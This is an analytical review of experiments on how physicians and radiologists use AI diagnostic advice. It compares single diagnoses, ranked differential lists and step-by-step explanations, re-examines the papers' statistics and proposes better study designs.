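| Vignettes | Correct with the list | Correct without the list |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| List contains the correct diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% |
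| List lacks the correct diagnosis | 30.7% | 38.6% |

Overall the list made no detectable difference. The 95% interval for the 1.1-point gain runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 12. The lower rows suggest why, since a gain on one half of the vignettes roughly cancels a loss on the other half. Neither of those differences is statistically significant either. (The paper's totals imply 65 correct answers in the middle row's comparison group instead of the 64 it reports, which would make that figure 73.9%.)

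If the two differences were real, the value of the list would depend heavily on its coverage. Using the corrected figure, a correct list adds about 10 points and a wrong one subtracts about 8, so the list helps on average once it contains the answer for more than about 44% of patients. At 80% coverage, the figure for GPT-4's lists in the radiology experiment, the gain would be nearly 7 points. These numbers are far too uncertain to use for a purchasing decision, but they do show that a trial which sets coverage at 50% can find no net benefit from software that would help at a higher coverage.

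The main paper's abstract reports that vignettes with a correct diagnosis on the AI's list had "the greatest positive effect" on accuracy, with an odds ratio of 7.68. Most of that ratio reflects how hard the cases were for both the software and people, and very little of it can be the effect of advice. Half of the answers in the calculation came from physicians who never saw a list, and these physicians also did far better on the vignettes where the AI was right, with roughly 73% correct compared with 38.6% on the others.

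### How many of the physicians' diagnoses came from the list

Harada and colleagues counted a commission error only when every diagnosis a physician wrote was wrong and also appeared on the AI's list. This happened in 26 of 176 answers (14.8%), but that total includes vignettes where the list contained the correct diagnosis. For the eight vignettes where it did not, the rate could be at most 29.5%, if all 26 errors occurred there. They report no matching count for the physicians without a list, who must sometimes have reached the same wrong diagnoses by themselves.

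It also reports that when the list contained the correct diagnosis, physicians failed to write it down in 15.9% of answers. Harada and colleagues call these omission errors, though the term usually refers to problems that the system also failed to point out. Physicians who had no list missed the same diagnoses more often, in over a quarter of their answers.

The second paper comes closer to measuring excess acceptance. Harada and colleagues checked whether each of the 975 diagnoses the physicians wrote matched any of the ten items on the AI's list, including diagnoses from physicians who had not seen the list.

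| Share of physicians' diagnoses that match the AI's list | With the list | Without the list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vignettes | 70.2% | 55.1% | 15 points |
| List contains the correct diagnosis | 84.1% | 70.9% | 13 points |
| List lacks the correct diagnosis | 56.1% | 39.9% | 16 points |
| Interns | 79.3% | 52.5% | 27 points |
| Residents | 69.9% | 54.6% | 15 points |
| Attending physicians | 63.7% | 56.4% | 7 points |
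| Physicians who trusted the AI | 78.0% | 55.0% | 23 points |
| Physicians who did not | 60.8% | 55.2% | 6 points |

When the list lacked the answer, more than half of the diagnoses physicians wrote matched it, but about 40% would have matched anyway. The excess is 16 percentage points under the any-item rule. Treating every diagnosis as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 25 points, but the true interval must be wider because only 22 people produced all the diagnoses. The list raised the match rate by about as much when it lacked the answer as when it included it. Physicians' diagnoses did match the list less often when it lacked the answer, but the same was true of physicians who couldn't see it. This suggests that much of the drop came from differences between the cases rather than from physicians recognizing that the list was wrong.

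Physicians could write three diagnoses per vignette, and the list influenced the third most. Across all vignettes, it raised the share of matching diagnoses by 10 points among physicians' first choices, 18 among their second and 19 among their third. The 16 points therefore do not mean that 16% of patients got a wrong diagnosis because of the list. Items from the list must have replaced other diagnoses the physicians would have written, because they wrote almost the same number with the list as without it (a median of 2.9 per vignette compared with 2.8).

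Interns made commission errors in 25.0% of their answers, compared with 12.5% for residents and 9.4% for attending physicians, which matches the large differences by seniority in the table. An adjusted analysis in the main paper found a statistically significant difference between interns and their seniors. But the group with the list included only three interns, so the comparison depends on their 12 errors, and the analysis treated each answer as coming from a different person. One unusually credulous intern could produce much of the effect. The interns may also have had good reason to follow the list. Interns were correct in 47.9% of answers with it and 37.5% without it, although this difference could easily be chance.

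Interns may have followed the list more because they saw it earlier, rather than because they knew less. Most residents and attending physicians told the researchers that they formed their own diagnoses before checking the list. Most interns looked at the list soon after reading the vignette. This possibility is relevant to Harada's 2024 experiment on the timing of advice.

The evidence on trust is weaker still. Physicians who trusted the AI made commission errors in 19.8% of answers, compared with 8.8% for those who did not, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for sex and experience (odds ratio 1.03). The study also measured trust with a single yes-or-no question about both the machine-written history and the list of diagnoses, although a physician could reasonably trust the history and doubt the list.

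### Hard cases with a language model

*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, preprint 2023; final version in *Nature*, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, which tested lists from a language model. The model is named AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in the final version. The researchers, all at Google, built it by training the company's PaLM 2 further on medical material. Because the model dates from 2023, current models may well produce lists that include the correct diagnosis more often.

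Twenty American internists diagnosed 302 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as puzzles for experts. Two internists read each case, and each first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without help. Both then revised their lists with access to internet search and the usual reference works, and one of the two, chosen at random, could also use the AI system AMIE.

| | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis among the first ten |
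|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Internists before any help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Internists after search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Internists after AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |

The results in the right-hand column support the case for lists. AMIE included the correct diagnosis in its list twice as often as it ranked that diagnosis first. Internists who used AMIE included the correct diagnosis in their own lists more often than those who used search. Independent specialists, who did not know where each list came from, judged the lists written with AMIE more comprehensive.

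The left-hand column shows that internists ranked the correct diagnosis first less than one percentage point more often with AMIE than with search. AMIE's advantage came almost entirely from correct diagnoses lower on the list, and the lists were also longer, with a median of six diagnoses without help, seven with search and eight with AMIE. A correct diagnosis in sixth place can still save a patient if it prompts the right test. But for a clinician who treats the diagnosis she thinks most likely, AMIE was little better than search at correcting that choice.

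Unlike Friedman's experiment, this one also measured how often people drop a correct diagnosis after an ordinary second look. With AMIE, internists added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. With search, they added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. The final totals imply that the AMIE group started with the correct diagnosis in 94 cases and the search group in 109, so both groups lost between 11% and 12% of their correct diagnoses. This evidence suggests that internists were about as likely to drop a correct diagnosis with AMIE as with search, and that some of the 117 losses in Friedman's experiment would probably have occurred without any program.

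That is reassuring about the average effect of a good model, but it does not measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice. AMIE's own list lacked the correct diagnosis in 125 of the 302 cases. The analysis counts how often internists added or dropped the correct diagnosis, but not how often they copied wrong ones from AMIE. An internist who replaced a wrong list with AMIE's wrong list is counted the same as one who kept a wrong list and ignored AMIE. Because the cases were hard, most internists started without the correct diagnosis, so few could drop it after seeing AMIE's list.

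AMIE alone also did better than the internists who used it. McDuff and colleagues suggest that the internists discarded suggestions they thought were wrong or irrelevant. They must have discarded some correct ones too, or never seen them. AMIE's answers could change with the internists' follow-up questions, so they may not have seen every correct diagnosis it gave when working alone. In interviews, clinicians described anchoring on the list they had made without help. The researchers suspect that the study design made this worse, since everyone had to commit to a list before opening AMIE.

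The advice in this experiment also included more than a list of diagnoses. The suggested opening was to ask AMIE for the ten most likely diagnoses "and why", and its replies averaged about 240 words. Internists asked roughly three questions per case. Any benefit from AMIE could have come from the diagnoses, the reasons or the chance to ask further questions.

### Why these experiments cannot rank the formats

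None of these experiments included a group that saw only a single suggested diagnosis. Friedman's and Berner's 2003 experiments compare physicians' diagnoses before and after using a program. Berner's 1999 study compares better lists with worse ones. Harada and colleagues compare a list with no list, and McDuff and colleagues compare a language model with search. Each experiment provides some evidence about the effect of having a list, but cannot separate it from the effect of receiving any machine advice. If the Japanese system had shown only its top suggestion, its influence on the physicians might have been weaker than 16 points, or much stronger.

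Comparing separate experiments does not show whether clinicians accept fewer wrong suggestions from a list than from a single diagnosis. Harada's commission error rate was 14.8%, while Gaube's radiologists accepted 49.6% of wrong single diagnoses. But Gaube's figure covers only cases with wrong advice, and Harada's also includes vignettes with the correct diagnosis on the list. Gaube's radiologists accepted or rejected one diagnosis, whereas Harada's physicians could write three and were not counted as making a commission error if any of them came from outside the list. The patients, the specialties and the quality of the errors also differed.

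When physicians may write three, ten or twenty diagnoses, they can easily add one from the AI without deciding whether they believe it. Giving full credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere in their answer favours AI advice presented as a list, because physicians may never act on the diagnosis that earns the credit. This scoring also hides some of the harm, since physicians are not penalised for putting a wrong diagnosis first as long as the correct one appears below it. A fair test of advice formats would also have to ask for one final diagnosis.

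Such a test could use Harada's vignettes and add a third group of physicians who see only the first item on each list. In four of the 16 vignettes, that item was the correct diagnosis, so the test would show whether the nine other diagnoses distract physicians from it. In another four, the correct diagnosis was fourth, fifth, eighth or ninth on the list. If the argument for lists is right, physicians who see the full list should do clearly better on these. In the remaining eight, the list did not include the correct diagnosis, so the test would show whether wrong alternatives make physicians more sceptical of the first diagnosis or just give them more wrong answers to choose from.

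With 11 physicians per group, each vignette would get only 11 answers per format, so the trial would need many more participants. Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101, but they had a language model write each format separately, so the errors could differ between formats.

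## One diagnosis, a list or step-by-step reasoning: the direct comparison

Spitzer and colleagues directly compared a single diagnosis, a list and a step-by-step explanation, which the earlier experiments on lists had not done. They gave separate groups of radiologists different forms of advice on the same 20 patients and asked everyone for one final diagnosis. Radiologists who saw a wrong list accepted it more than twice as often as those who saw a wrong single diagnosis or a wrong step-by-step explanation. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, which may explain part or even most of the difference in acceptance.

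### The radiologists, the patients and the advice

The 101 participants were licensed radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. They worked online, typed their diagnoses in their own words and had no upper time limit. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of puzzles that are normally multiple-choice. Each case had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images.

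Three radiologists on the research team rated the difficulty of the 20 cases from 1 to 5. Eight got the easiest rating and the other 12 got a 3 or higher. The easiest cases included cancer that had spread through the brain, and the harder ones included infantile hepatic hemangiomas (blood-vessel tumours in a baby's liver). Only fully correct answers counted, so a radiologist who recognised a blocked stomach outlet but not the rare syndrome that caused it got no credit. Giving credit for such answers led to similar results.

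GPT-4 wrote all the advice from the text and images. Spitzer and colleagues used three prompts, which were roughly to diagnose the patient, to diagnose by listing and explaining diagnoses, or to diagnose and explain step by step. They used a version labelled 2024-02-15-preview, which was well behind the leading models when the paper came out in April 2026.

| Form of advice | Radiologists | Average length | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct |
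|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – |
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 63 words | 15 of 20 |
| Ranked list | 30 | 209 words | 13 of 20 (3 more in second place) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 189 words | 16 of 20 |

The lists contained justifications as well as diagnoses, though Spitzer and colleagues describe them inconsistently. They write in their results that each diagnosis had a short justification, but in their discussion that the options came without explicit reasoning. The published list for the woman with the eye tumour does have justifications, which support metastatic carcinoma and mostly count against the other four diagnoses. So the experiment does not compare advice that includes reasons with advice that doesn't.

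The cases are public, so GPT-4's training data might have included them. The researchers gave it the beginnings of the case descriptions and asked it to continue, and its versions differed greatly from the originals. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have memorised the wording, though it could still have learned some of the answers. Some radiologists in the group without advice searched the internet, as they might at work, but none reported using a language model.

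Spitzer and colleagues give the wrong dates for the study. They write that it ran from 21 November to 1 December 2025, but *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025), a preprint dated March 2025, had already reported the same 2,020 diagnoses and identical results. The ethics approval has a 2024 number, so the study probably ran in late 2024. The error doesn't affect the results, but the paper also contains an unclear sentence about an important result.

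### Accuracy with each format

The main outcome was the share of the 20 patients whom each radiologist diagnosed correctly.

| Form of advice | Difference from no advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step explanation | +12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the step-by-step group did clearly better than the group without advice. It also beat the list group by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3) and the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). The 7.2-point lead is uncertain because its P value of 0.040 would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The list and single-diagnosis groups were only 2.5 points apart, which could easily be due to chance.

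The groups were so small that one could have ended up with better radiologists, so Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for medical experience, expertise in radiology, weekly hours spent inspecting images, computer skills and experience with medical AI. They report that the step-by-step group then led the control group by 15.1 points, and seem to report that it led the list group by 3.9 points, which was not significant (−3.9 to 11.7, P = 0.325). If that second result is correct, it would undermine the main comparison.

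But the passage also gives the same result, 7.0 points with P = 0.081, for two different comparisons. More likely, 15.1, 7.0 and 3.9 are the leads of the step-by-step, single-diagnosis and list groups over the control group, since they follow the same order as the unadjusted leads of 12.2, 5.0 and 2.5. On that reading, step-by-step explanations would still lead lists by about 11 points. The team has published its data and code, so rerunning the regression would show which reading is correct.

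Another analysis adjusted for decision time and the length of the advice and answers. Compared with no advice, the step-by-step group scored 4.6 points higher and the list group 4.8 points lower, both statistically significant differences. These results are hard to interpret because everyone in a group read the same texts and the length of the advice depended largely on its format.

Dropouts may also have made the groups differ. Of the 156 people who consented, 42 did not finish and 11 failed an attention check, and two entries were duplicates. Randomization balances groups at the start, but people may give up at different rates when one group has three times as much advice to read as another.

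### How radiologists used right and wrong advice

Spitzer and colleagues classified the advice separately by whether GPT-4's diagnosis was correct and whether its explanation was correct. A model can describe the findings accurately but draw the wrong conclusion, or reach the right conclusion by a poor argument. For the woman with the eye tumour, the step-by-step text gives the correct diagnosis, melanoma, but presents the removal of her eye as "pathological confirmation", although the case description includes no tissue results.

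The table shows adherence for each combination:

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis correct, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The researchers expected the gap in the step-by-step column. The step-by-step prompt makes GPT-4 build an argument towards its diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis comes with a faulty argument.

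They interpret the high acceptance rates for wrong lists as automation bias, and suggest that five named options can look like the full set of possibilities. LMU Munich's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a press release about the experiment, warns that "short answers and unelaborated lists can foster misplaced confidence". The results don't support the claim about short answers, since radiologists accepted wrong single diagnoses about as rarely as wrong step-by-step explanations. "Unelaborated" is also a poor description of the lists, which were the longest texts in the experiment.

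The results also cast doubt on Spitzer and colleagues' view that the step-by-step group succeeded because its radiologists could follow the reasoning and so tell good advice from bad. If that were the main reason, they should have accepted fewer wrong diagnoses than the single-diagnosis group, which had much less reasoning to check, but they did not. Faulty arguments should also have put them off some correct diagnoses, yet they accepted more than 90% of those whether the argument was sound or not.

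When a radiologist recognises the right diagnosis and ignores a bad argument for it, she is relying on her own knowledge rather than on the explanation. The researchers conclude that errors in the explanation affected adherence less than errors in the diagnosis did. Participants rated the three formats as similarly helpful.

### How few mistakes the rates rest on

Each adherence rate is based on dozens of answers but only a few wrong suggestions. If every radiologist answered every case, we can work out the number of cases from the percentages. Since 24 radiologists saw each single-diagnosis suggestion, the 30.6% must be 22 of 72 answers, from three cases. That leaves two cases for the 25.0%, or 12 of 48 answers. The 30.4% for step-by-step explanations is 28 of 92 answers, from four cases.

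The reported rates for the lists don't match the published description. Spitzer and colleagues write that they judged adherence by the first item, which would make 13 lists right and seven wrong. But with 30 radiologists, the two rates for correct lists fit ten cases (263 of 300 answers, or 87.7%) and six cases (135 of 180, or 75.0%), and no split of 13 cases gives both rates. The total of 16 matches the number of lists that had the correct diagnosis anywhere among their five items. The rates for wrong lists therefore probably come from only the four cases whose lists omitted the correct diagnosis.

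If so, the 63.3% and 80.0% leave out the three lists with the correct diagnosis in second place, the cases in which a list is most likely to help. The published rates would then describe what radiologists do when all five suggestions are wrong, which is the least favourable test of a list.

Combining the rows for wrong diagnoses gives an adherence of 28% for single diagnoses and 30% for step-by-step explanations. For lists it is between 68% and 76%, depending on how the four cases divide between the two rows. One or two unusually tempting errors could produce much of this gap of around 40 points, because one format had four mistakes and another had four or five different ones. The gap would be far too large for chance if all the answers were independent, but when 30 radiologists read the same misleading list, they are all reacting to one mistake.

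Radiologists might have made some of these errors even without advice. "Metastatic carcinoma" is a natural answer for a patient with liver masses and swollen lymph nodes, and some radiologists would surely write it unprompted. The published rates include these answers, so they don't measure excess acceptance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55% of unaided radiologists would make the mistakes in the four lists and 15% would make those in the single diagnoses. If adherence is 70% for lists and 28% for single diagnoses, excess acceptance is nearly the same, at 15 points for lists and 13 for single diagnoses. If the unaided rate is instead 15% for both, excess acceptance is 55 points for lists and still 13 for single diagnoses.

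Existing data are enough to choose between these possibilities. The 24 radiologists in the control group diagnosed the same patients, so someone could count how many of them wrote each of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses without having seen it.

Rejecting a wrong suggestion also does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, and with step-by-step prompting it was right for 80% of the patients. The step-by-step group must therefore have given fewer than 368 correct diagnoses out of 460. It gave about 340 of those by accepting correct advice, which leaves fewer than 28 for the four cases with wrong advice. The group rejected the wrong suggestion 64 times in those cases, so more than half of those times it gave another wrong diagnosis instead. Spitzer and colleagues did not assess how much these errors might harm patients.

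### Whether the format or the quality of the advice made the difference

GPT-4's first diagnosis was correct for 16 of the 20 patients in the step-by-step format but only 13 in the lists, which alone would give the step-by-step group an advantage. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists' accuracy was about 40 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice. If wrong advice lowered these radiologists' accuracy as much, three more wrong suggestions among 20 patients would lower average accuracy by 6 points, more than half of the 9.7-point gap between the two groups. This rough estimate is probably high, because the three lists gave the correct diagnosis second.

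Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this problem in two ways. One was a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. In this regression, the odds of a correct answer with a step-by-step explanation were 1.7 times those with a single diagnosis and 2.8 times those with a list.

However, the regression makes a fair comparison with lists only if it treats the three lists with a wrong first item as wrong advice, and it may not have. In a related analysis of GPT-4's own accuracy, the researchers found no difference at all between the step-by-step and list formats, which is true only if a list counts as correct when the right diagnosis appears anywhere on it. If the regression used the same rule, it did not correct for this difference in the quality of the advice.

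The other attempt kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or wrong in all three. The list group did best, with 95.8% correct, compared with 94.0% for the step-by-step group, 89.6% for the single-diagnosis group and 77.6% without advice. These percentages are consistent with eight cases. The advice must have been correct in practically all of them. If it had been wrong in even one, the list group could have reached 95.8% only if at least two thirds of its radiologists had rejected the error. So lists work very well when the advice is right, but this analysis cannot show whether they make radiologists more likely to accept a mistake.

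The results for the other 12 cases follow from these figures:

*Advantage in the other 12 cases = (20 × overall advantage − 8 × advantage in the eight equal cases) ÷ 12*

| Form of advice | Advantage over no advice, all 20 cases | Eight equal cases | Other 12 cases | Correct first diagnoses in the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 | +12.0 | +0.3 | 7 |
| Ranked list | +2.5 | +18.2 | −8.0 | 5 |
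| Step-by-step explanation | +12.2 | +16.4 | +9.4 | 8 |

In the 12 cases where the quality of the advice differed, the list group did worse than radiologists without advice. This is the experiment's most worrying result for lists, though it has no confidence interval. But the groups also rank in exactly the order of how often GPT-4's first diagnosis was right. This could be because lists make mistakes harder to reject, or because radiologists tended to follow the first diagnosis they saw, regardless of format. Twelve patients are too few to tell which explanation is right.

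Spitzer and colleagues consider the differences in GPT-4's accuracy between formats a strength of the experiment, since they would also occur in real use. That is fair if a hospital is choosing between these three prompts for this model, because more accurate advice is one reason to prefer a prompt. But a newer model might make the same mistakes in every format, and the experiment doesn't show whether a list from such a model would mislead more radiologists than the other formats would.

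### Years of practice and subspecialty

Experience did not visibly change how the formats ranked on accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues compared 46 participants with less than 12 years in radiology and 53 with 12 years or more. The step-by-step group tended to be more accurate than the control and list groups, and the pattern was similar for radiologists with basic and advanced computer skills and for easier and harder cases. But each experience group had only about a dozen radiologists per format, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect of experience.

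When subspecialists read cases in their own field, the advantages over no advice were close to those for the whole sample, although one might expect subspecialists to spot mistakes more easily there. The advantage was 13.0 points with step-by-step explanations (P = 0.003), 7.9 with single diagnoses (P = 0.057) and 3.7 with lists (P = 0.351). General radiologists, tested on all 20 cases, also did better with step-by-step explanations than with lists (P = 0.011), but the advantage of step-by-step explanations over single diagnoses was borderline (P = 0.0504).

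The sample includes fewer subspecialists than the 66 that Spitzer and colleagues report. That figure is the total number of subspecialty selections (24 for abdominal imaging, 20 for neuroradiology, nine for head and neck, eight for cardiothoracic imaging and five for pediatric radiology), so anyone who selected two is counted twice. Some subspecialists may also be among the 57 general radiologists, because participants could select more than one area. These comparisons are also of overall accuracy, so they don't show whether subspecialists are better at rejecting a wrong list.

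### An experiment that would isolate the format

To find out whether a list itself makes a mistake harder to reject, researchers would have to show the same mistake in every format. For the woman with the eye tumour, every radiologist who got wrong advice would see metastatic carcinoma either alone, at the top of a list or as the conclusion of step-by-step reasoning. Other radiologists would diagnose her without advice to provide a baseline.

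The list should come in two versions, one with melanoma in second place and one without it. If the argument for lists is right, radiologists should find the melanoma and reject the carcinoma when the list includes both. If a list of five makes radiologists feel that the search is finished, they should do worse with the list that omits melanoma than with carcinoma alone. A later experiment could remove the justifications from the lists, to separate the effect of naming the alternatives from that of arguing against them.

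Most of the other patients would come with correct advice, again with the same first diagnosis in every format. This would keep participants from learning to distrust all advice. It would also show whether a format protects against mistakes only by making radiologists ignore advice.

Each radiologist could see every format on different patients, with the formats rotated so that each patient appears in all of them. Differences in radiologists' skill and case difficulty would then largely cancel out. The experiment would not need many more radiologists than the 101 Spitzer and colleagues recruited. Researchers need about 170 answers per format for the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 55%, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be similar. If 100 radiologists each saw ten patients from the wrong-advice set, two in each of the five conditions,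 they would supply 200 answers per condition. Those patients should come from a pool of several dozen, so that the result doesn't depend on a single tempting error.

The main drawback is some loss of realism. The model would have to argue for a diagnosis the researchers chose in advance, and its argument could be more or less convincing than one it wrote unprompted. Researchers could limit the problem by using only mistakes the model had made on its own in at least one format, as GPT-4 did with metastatic carcinoma.

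## Why a list can widen or narrow a clinician's search

In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists did very well with lists that were right and badly with lists that were wrong. That result fits both the argument that a list widens a clinician's search and the argument that it narrows it. The first is the usual argument for a differential diagnosis, that the alternatives keep a clinician from settling too early and one of them may be correct. It also assumes, less obviously, that clinicians recognise the correct diagnosis when they read it more easily than they recall it unprompted.

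A list may narrow the search because five named conditions look like the result of a finished search, so the clinician considers fewer alternatives herself. She may treat a condition that is not on the list as unlikely, or never think of it. If the correct diagnosis is missing from the list, she would then find it less often than if she had seen only one suggestion and looked for others.

Both arguments can be true, because they concern different patients. A list can widen the search only if it includes the correct diagnosis below first place. Narrowing does harm when the correct diagnosis is missing from the list, as melanoma was for the woman with the eye tumour. Both effects are smaller if clinicians mostly stick to what they thought before they saw the list, as Berner's residents did.

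Clinicians have some reason to doubt a diagnosis that the software doesn't list. If its lists include the correct answer for 80% of patients, a diagnosis's absence from the list makes it less likely. But a single suggestion that is right for 75% of patients is nearly as strong evidence against the diagnoses it doesn't name. A clinician who weighed the evidence properly would be almost as reluctant to look elsewhere after a single suggestion as after a list, so a large difference in reluctance would have to come from how people read lists.

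### The car that would not start

The best-known evidence for narrowing comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), a study of diagrams that engineers use to set out everything that could go wrong with a system. The study's diagram covered the reasons a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism), most of them divided into specific causes such as lights left on or a cracked distributor cap. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems".

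The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and to divide the delays among the branches. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups each saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. In the instructions, the researchers told everyone that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities.

If students had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the share of the deleted branches into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the averages:

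| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | No starting, ignition or mischief (29) | No battery, fuel or engine (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other" if nothing had escaped notice | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

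In the middle column, the deleted branches accounted for 39 points. Students moved only about 6 of these to "all other problems" and gave the rest to the causes still listed. Students who saw the other pruned tree did slightly better, moving 15 of 53 points to "all other problems". In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience made the same mistake. The 16 who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches assigned 21.5% to "all other problems". Based on the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, they should have assigned 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to that category and the students only 16%, though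 the groups are small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree but still did not adjust fully.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people overlook causes left out of a fault tree. The availability explanation is that people don't think of causes they aren't shown. The ambiguity explanation is that they are unsure where a missing cause belongs and file it under a branch that is still there. A radiologist who reads "metastatic carcinoma" loosely, for example, might include a melanoma that has spread. The credibility explanation is that people assume whoever drew the tree left out only trivial causes. If credibility is the main reason, a list from software with a good reputation would narrow a clinician's search more than the same list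 from software with a poor reputation, whereas availability would narrow the search even if the clinician distrusted the source.

### Whether five options feel more complete than two

Spitzer and colleagues write that a list of five diagnoses creates a stronger illusion of completeness than a shorter one would, which makes physicians less likely to consider diagnoses it omits. They cite only the 1978 paper for this more specific claim.

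The fault-tree experiments don't establish this. Students gave "all other problems" 7.8% when they saw six named causes and more when they saw three, but a smaller share was right for the full tree because the six causes covered more of what goes wrong with cars. The illusion is the gap between the share people gave "all other problems" and the share they should have given. The researchers could calculate that gap only for the trees with three named causes, so nobody knows whether 7.8% was too low for the full tree.

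Testing the claim would require a shorter and a longer list that both omit the correct diagnosis. For the eye tumour, some radiologists would see only metastatic carcinoma and orbital lymphoma, and others would see all five of GPT-4's suggestions. Both lists omit melanoma, the correct diagnosis. Each radiologist would then estimate the chance that the correct diagnosis is not on the list. If the claim is right, those who saw five suggestions should give lower estimates.

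The trees in Fischhoff and colleagues had four to eight branches, so the experiments also didn't test anything like a single suggestion. The results show that three named causes are enough to hide a large omission. The amount of detail in the tree made little difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that filling out a list makes it more convincing.

The students' task also differed from diagnosis because they divided up 100 imaginary delays, while a radiologist has to name one disease in one patient. The students saw a line for "all other problems", which GPT-4's lists lacked, so the narrowing could be stronger in radiologists than in students.

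When GPT-4's lists of five diagnoses included the correct one, it was always in first or second place. Spitzer and colleagues use this to argue that more than five suggestions would add little, but it also suggests that two would have been enough. If longer lists do feel more complete, the last three suggestions added risk without any benefit.

### A simple model of the trade-off

How often clinicians end up with the correct diagnosis depends on how often the advice contains it and on what they do in each case:

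*Accuracy = c·s + (1 − c)·g*

Here *c* is coverage, which for a single diagnosis is how often it is right. The term *s* is the chance that the clinician chooses the correct diagnosis when the advice contains it, and *g* is the chance that she finds it when the advice does not. The widening argument is that a list raises *c* enough to outweigh any losses elsewhere, and the narrowing argument is that a list lowers *g*.

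In this example, the coverage figures are GPT-4's from the radiology experiment and the rest are invented:

| Advice | c | s | g | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 79% |
| Ranked list | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 68% |

The list contains the correct diagnosis more often, but clinicians' accuracy is still 11 points lower with it. If we change one number at a time, raising coverage from 0.75 to 0.80 adds about 2 points. Lowering *s* to 0.80, because some clinicians pick the wrong item from a list that has the right one, subtracts 8. Lowering *g* to 0.20 subtracts another 5. With these numbers, narrowing accounts for less of the loss than picking the wrong item does. Although *g* falls by more than half, it applies only to the fifth of patients whose diagnosis is missing from the list.

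If only one number changes, it has to change a lot for the list to overtake the single diagnosis. The list matches the single diagnosis if *s* rises to 0.93 or coverage to 98%. Relying on *g* alone would hardly be realistic, since clinicians would have to find 74% of the missing diagnoses, compared with the 45% they find after a wrong single suggestion. Smaller changes in both *s* and *g* would also be enough. If clinicians choose from a list as well as they handle a single diagnosis (*s* = 0.90), the list does better once *g* exceeds 0.34.

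The comparison becomes simpler if both formats start with the same diagnosis and clinicians do equally well whenever that diagnosis is right. Then only two groups of patients matter:

*List's advantage = b·(s₂ − g₁) − m·(g₁ − g₂)*

The share of patients whose correct diagnosis is on the list but not first is *b*, and the share whose correct diagnosis is missing altogether is *m*. Clinicians choose a correct diagnosis from lower down the list with probability *s₂*. They find it with probability *g₁* after a wrong single diagnosis, and *g₂* after a list that lacks it. (To keep the formula short, *g₁* is the same for both groups, although missing diagnoses are probably harder to think of.)

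GPT-4's lists had *b* = 15% and *m* = 20%. Google's model AMIE was tested on much harder cases, but its figures on its own were in almost the same ratio, at 30% and 41%. In both experiments, narrowing could harm about four patients for every three the alternatives could help. To break even, a list therefore has to gain about a third more per patient it could help than it loses per patient it could harm. If *g* falls from 0.45 to 0.20, as in the example, clinicians would have to choose the correct diagnosis 78% of the time when it is lower on the list.

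Few real values exist for these probabilities. Harada's experiment in Japan comes closest to providing them, but it compares clinicians who saw a list with clinicians who saw no advice, while *g₁* describes clinicians who have just read a wrong single diagnosis. The public data from the radiology experiment would give rough estimates, although the estimate of *s₂* would depend on only three patients.

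### Lists that grow when the model is unsure

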